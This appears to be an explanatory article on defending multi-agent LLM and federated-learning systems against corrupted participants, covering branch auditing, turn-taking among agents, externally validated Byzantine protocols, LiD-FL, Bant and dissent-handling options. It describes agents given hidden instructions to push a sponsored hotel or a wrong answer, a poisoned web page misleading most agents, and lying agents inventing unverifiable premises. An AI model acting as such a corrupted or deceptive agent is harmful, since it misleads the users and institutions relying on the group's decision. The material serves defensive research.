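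In an example about pizza, the auditor rejected one branch for mixing up quantities for different pizza sizes and another for counting Kate without any basis in the question. The remaining branch had fewer votes but the right answer.

An auditor given the number of agents supporting each branch may just follow the majority. Yang and colleagues therefore trained their auditor on pairs of right and wrong branches in which the right one did not always have more support.

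On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but at least one agent was right, the auditor found the right answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 6.7% for a model that judged the complete answers. When the majority was right, the auditor kept the right answer 97.3% of the time. On harder competition problems, it found the right answer in 81.8% of the correct-minority cases and kept it in 91.7% of the correct-majority cases. At these rates, auditing school problems gives more right answers than following the majority if there is at least one correct-minority case for every 24 correct-majority cases. Competition problems require at least one for about every ten.

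Overall, auditing raised accuracy by about 3.2 points over voting and processed 45% less text than judging complete answers. However, the agents all ran small models. With the strongest of them, the gain on school mathematics was at most 0.7 points, because voting was already over 92% accurate.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that auditing cannot help when every agent follows the same wrong reasoning. It also catches only errors that show up in the text. "The file shows 5 °C, so the vaccine stayed cold" is sound reasoning even if the temperature logger has drifted, and a lying agent could invent a premise that the auditor cannot check.

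### Taking turns on one unfinished answer

*The Consensus Trap* (Liu, Du, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a minority intervene before the group has an answer. Five agents take turns adding up to 100 tokens, roughly 75 words, to a shared text. In the paper's example, three of the five agents a travel assistant consults have private instructions to recommend a sponsored hotel. If one of the other two writes that the hotel has too few rooms, every later agent continues from a text that contains this objection. The agents write five such texts, and the most common final answer wins.

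The paper also proves that counting final answers cannot achieve this. A rule that usually withstands two corrupted agents out of five must usually choose the answer of the other three. It receives the same votes when those three are the corrupted ones, so it then usually chooses the wrong answer. The proof assumes that the rule treats all agents and all answers alike, so it does not cover a federation in which some agents are already known to be more trustworthy.

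To test the method, the researchers gave some agents a private instruction that favoured the same wrong answer, either as confident advice or as a direct order. They used five models and six sets of reasoning problems. The table shows the gain or loss in accuracy, in points, when agents took turns instead of voting, averaged over models and problem sets.

| Corrupted agents out of five | Advice | Direct order |
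|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| 2 | +0.2 | −10.8 |
| 3 | +28.0 | +29.3 |
| 4 | +22.2 | +8.7 |

With three agents under advice, Llama 3.3's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 89.1% on problems about tracking objects that people swap. But two agents under a direct order, which a vote would have overruled, lowered one Qwen model's accuracy on short logic puzzles from 99.2% to 60.9% when they could write part of every text.

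Judging by the direct-order results for two and three corrupted agents, taking turns beats voting only if having three corrupted agents is more than about a third as likely as having two. If attackers corrupted each agent independently, each agent's chance of being corrupted would have to be over a quarter to meet this condition. The condition is easier to meet if one cause, such as a poisoned web page, can mislead most of the agents together. *The Consensus Trap* likewise recommends ordinary voting unless a corrupted majority is plausible.

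Whether the minority prevails depends on how much each turn changes the text. Suppose an honest turn improves it by at least *R* on average and a corrupted turn worsens it by at most *D*. With two honest agents and three corrupted ones, the text improves on average if 2*R* > 3*D*. In a pilot with 32 questions, the researchers measured how strongly the text favoured the right answer over the planted one after each turn. Over a full round, the two honest turns added 0.70 to the log-odds and the three corrupted turns removed 0.14, so the odds typically rose by a factor of about 1.8. However, only 57% of rounds moved the text towards the right answer.

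The corrupted agents in these tests followed a fixed instruction. An agent that invented convincing "corrections" could make *D* much larger. All the problems also had checkable answers, which makes it easier for an honest agent to write a correction that the others will accept.

### One valid proof against any number of votes

If every node can check an answer for itself, the group does not have to judge who argued better. *Secure and Efficient Asynchronous Broadcast Protocols* (Cachin, Kursawe and colleagues, 2001) introduced *external validity*, the requirement that a decision pass a test *Q* that every node can run. A proposal may include a proof that the test takes as input.

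Suppose ten agents have to factor 8,051, and *Q* accepts any two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Nine honest agents believe the number is prime. The tenth sends them 83 and 97. They multiply the numbers, find that the pair passes, and can now propose it themselves. Their earlier belief has no effect because no proposal based on it could pass the test. The usual limit of three Byzantine agents out of ten still applies, since a Byzantine agent can ignore the test. But any number of honest agents may start out wrong.

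Often only one of the possible answers can be proved. Suppose each thermometer signs its readings with a key that all ten nodes of the shipment record know. A signed reading of 12 °C proves that a registered thermometer recorded that temperature, but nothing comparable proves that no thermometer recorded it. If *Q* accepts "it stayed cold" without proof, both answers pass and the protocol may choose either.

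The federation therefore needs a protocol biased toward the answer that has a proof. Cachin and colleagues define one for yes-or-no decisions. If at least *f* + 1 honest nodes start with a valid proof of the favored answer, every honest node decides on it. With ten nodes and *f* = 3, this takes four honest nodes, so the hospital has to get its signed reading to at least three other honest nodes before the decision starts. One correct node can supply the evidence, but its answer may still not be chosen if the network delays its message.

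A malicious minority can do little against such a rule. Repeating a false proposal or arguing for it well does not help it pass, and the other nodes lose only the time it takes to run the test. To get a false proposal accepted, an attacker would need a stolen key or a flaw in the test.

External validity guarantees only what the test checks. A signature shows which thermometer produced a reading, but not that the thermometer was accurate or even in the crate, so the drifted logger's file would pass. A program can pass every test and still fail on other inputs. On Holesky, most copies of the test contained the same mistake. For some questions, such as the one about the early tumour, there may be no conclusive test in time.

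### Training a model when most clients are malicious

Robust aggregation rules fail once half the clients may be faulty. Two federated learning methods work beyond that limit by testing models or updates on data.

*LiD-FL*, by Liu, Shan and colleagues, keeps a list of *q* candidate models instead of one. In each round, the server picks a model and a client at random, the client trains the model on its own data, and the server adds the result to the list. Every client then votes for the model with the smallest error on that client's validation data, and the server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

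A model with more than 1/(*q* + 1) of the votes cannot come last, so malicious clients cannot remove it from the list. If 40% of the clients are honest and all vote for the same good model, a list of two models is long enough to keep it, because 40% is more than a third. If only 20% are honest, the list needs five models. Malicious clients can still keep bad models on the list.

With 35 clients, 60% of them malicious, LiD-FL reached 71% to 73% accuracy on images of handwritten characters under six kinds of attack. Each of the four rules tested alongside it, including the median, fell to 1% or less under at least one attack. LiD-FL's figures are for the best model on the list it produces, so a client still has to find that model using its own data.

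LiD-FL relies on a known minimum share of honest clients and on their validation data. If an attacker can add clients without limit, the server cannot know that minimum. The method also does not ensure a single shared model, since two hospitals may pick different ones. In principle, this could let the children's hospital choose a model that works for its patients. However, the guarantee assumes that all clients draw their data from the same source, and Liu and colleagues leave differing data to future work.

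In *Bant*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues give the server a small trusted dataset. The server applies each client's update separately and measures how much it reduces the model's error on this data. Suppose the error is 0.50, and three updates would change it to 0.44, 0.48 and 0.60. The first two reduce it by 0.06 and 0.02, so they get weights of 75% and 25%, and the third gets none.

Training is noisy, so an honest update can look harmful in a single round. Bant therefore mixes each new weight with the client's weight from earlier rounds. If all three clients started with a weight of one third and the old and new weights count equally, their weights become 54%, 29% and 17%. The server still leaves out the third update in this round because it would increase the error, but the client keeps some weight for later rounds.

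Bant needs only one honest client, plus trusted data that resemble the clients' own. MBZUAI's *The search for an antidote to Byzantine attacks* (2026), an article from a university involved in the research, explains that the same check can catch honest mistakes, such as doctors labelling records wrongly. The researchers tested Bant on heart recordings from five hospitals, using only 100 records from a public collection as the trusted data. They measured performance as the square root of sensitivity times specificity, so a perfect detector scores 1. For one heart rhythm disorder, Bant scored 0.953 without an attack and 0.948 when 60% of the clients sent random updates. Most of the other defences scored below 0.6 under that attack.

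That measure doesn't capture all of the damage. When 80% of the clients sent a reversed version of the honest average, Bant still scored 0.946, but its F1 score, which also reflects false alarms, fell from 0.830 to 0.676.

Molodtsov and colleagues acknowledge that remembered weights also let an attacker keep trust it has built up. Ignoring updates that increase the error on the trusted data limits the harm, but an attacker could still hide a change that those data do not reveal. The trusted data can also lead the server to exclude a correct minority. If they cover only adults, an update that helps children may increase the error, and the server will then leave out the children's hospital, just as the median did.

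### What to do when nothing settles the question in time

When a federation has no proof, trusted data or reliable way to judge the arguments, it can still choose how to handle the disagreement.

The simplest option is to *abstain* when the nodes disagree. In He and colleagues' test, this would have left 39.1% of the questions unanswered, and the remaining answers might have been no more accurate. On the pronoun questions, which have two possible answers, the paper's counts imply that the majority was right in 86% of split votes and 84% of unanimous ones. The agents had already discussed the questions, so some votes may have been unanimous only because agents gave in to the others.

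Abstention is also easy to abuse. If one dissenting vote stops a decision, every node has a veto, as under a unanimity rule. Requiring *f* + 1 dissenters takes the veto away from a malicious minority, but also from an honest node that dissents alone.

*Recording dissent* causes no delay. The entry for the shipment could read "released, nine votes to one", with the hospital's signed reading attached. If patients later turn out to be unprotected, investigators can start with that reading, and the federation can use the case to estimate how often each node is right. An expelled hospital that copies the current record to rejoin would also recover its own objection.

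A malicious node can fill the record with false objections. The federation can limit the length of each objection and show which node made it, so that a node with a history of false alarms loses credibility. It should also be careful about giving other agents these objections as evidence, because in Yan and colleagues' experiment, honest agents kept repeating a liar's account after the liar had left.

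In a *human review*, a person can gather new evidence, such as a calibration test of the thermometer and the logger, which would add much more than rereading the same arguments. People cannot review everything, so the federation has to choose cases. The classifier from He and colleagues could help with that choice. If a person had reviewed only the 48 votes it overturned and judged them all correctly, the gain would have been 2.2 points instead of 1.71. Reviewing every split would have offered the full 10 points but taken 14 times as many reviews.

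Malicious nodes can waste reviewers' time with false alarms, and tired reviewers may start to dismiss true ones. One remedy is to give each node a fixed number of review requests, say two a month, and return a request whenever the review finds the node was right. Three malicious nodes could then force at most six pointless reviews a month, while a hospital that keeps being right could keep asking. This works only if reviewers can usually establish the truth. If they dismiss correct objections for lack of evidence, the hospital runs out of requests as quickly as a malicious node does.

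A federation can also *delay irreversible acts*, such as injecting the vaccine, while a credible objection is open. One objection could trigger a fixed delay of perhaps 24 hours, after which the majority's decision takes effect unless new evidence has arrived. Further objections should not extend the delay, because three malicious nodes could then object one after another and hold up the shipment for three days.

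A fixed limit on the delay keeps a malicious minority from blocking a decision forever, but even a day's delay can do harm. If the clinic has patients waiting during an outbreak, that day may be all an attacker wants. The federation therefore has to decide in advance, for each kind of action, whether waiting or going ahead is safer, and allow the delay only when waiting is safer.
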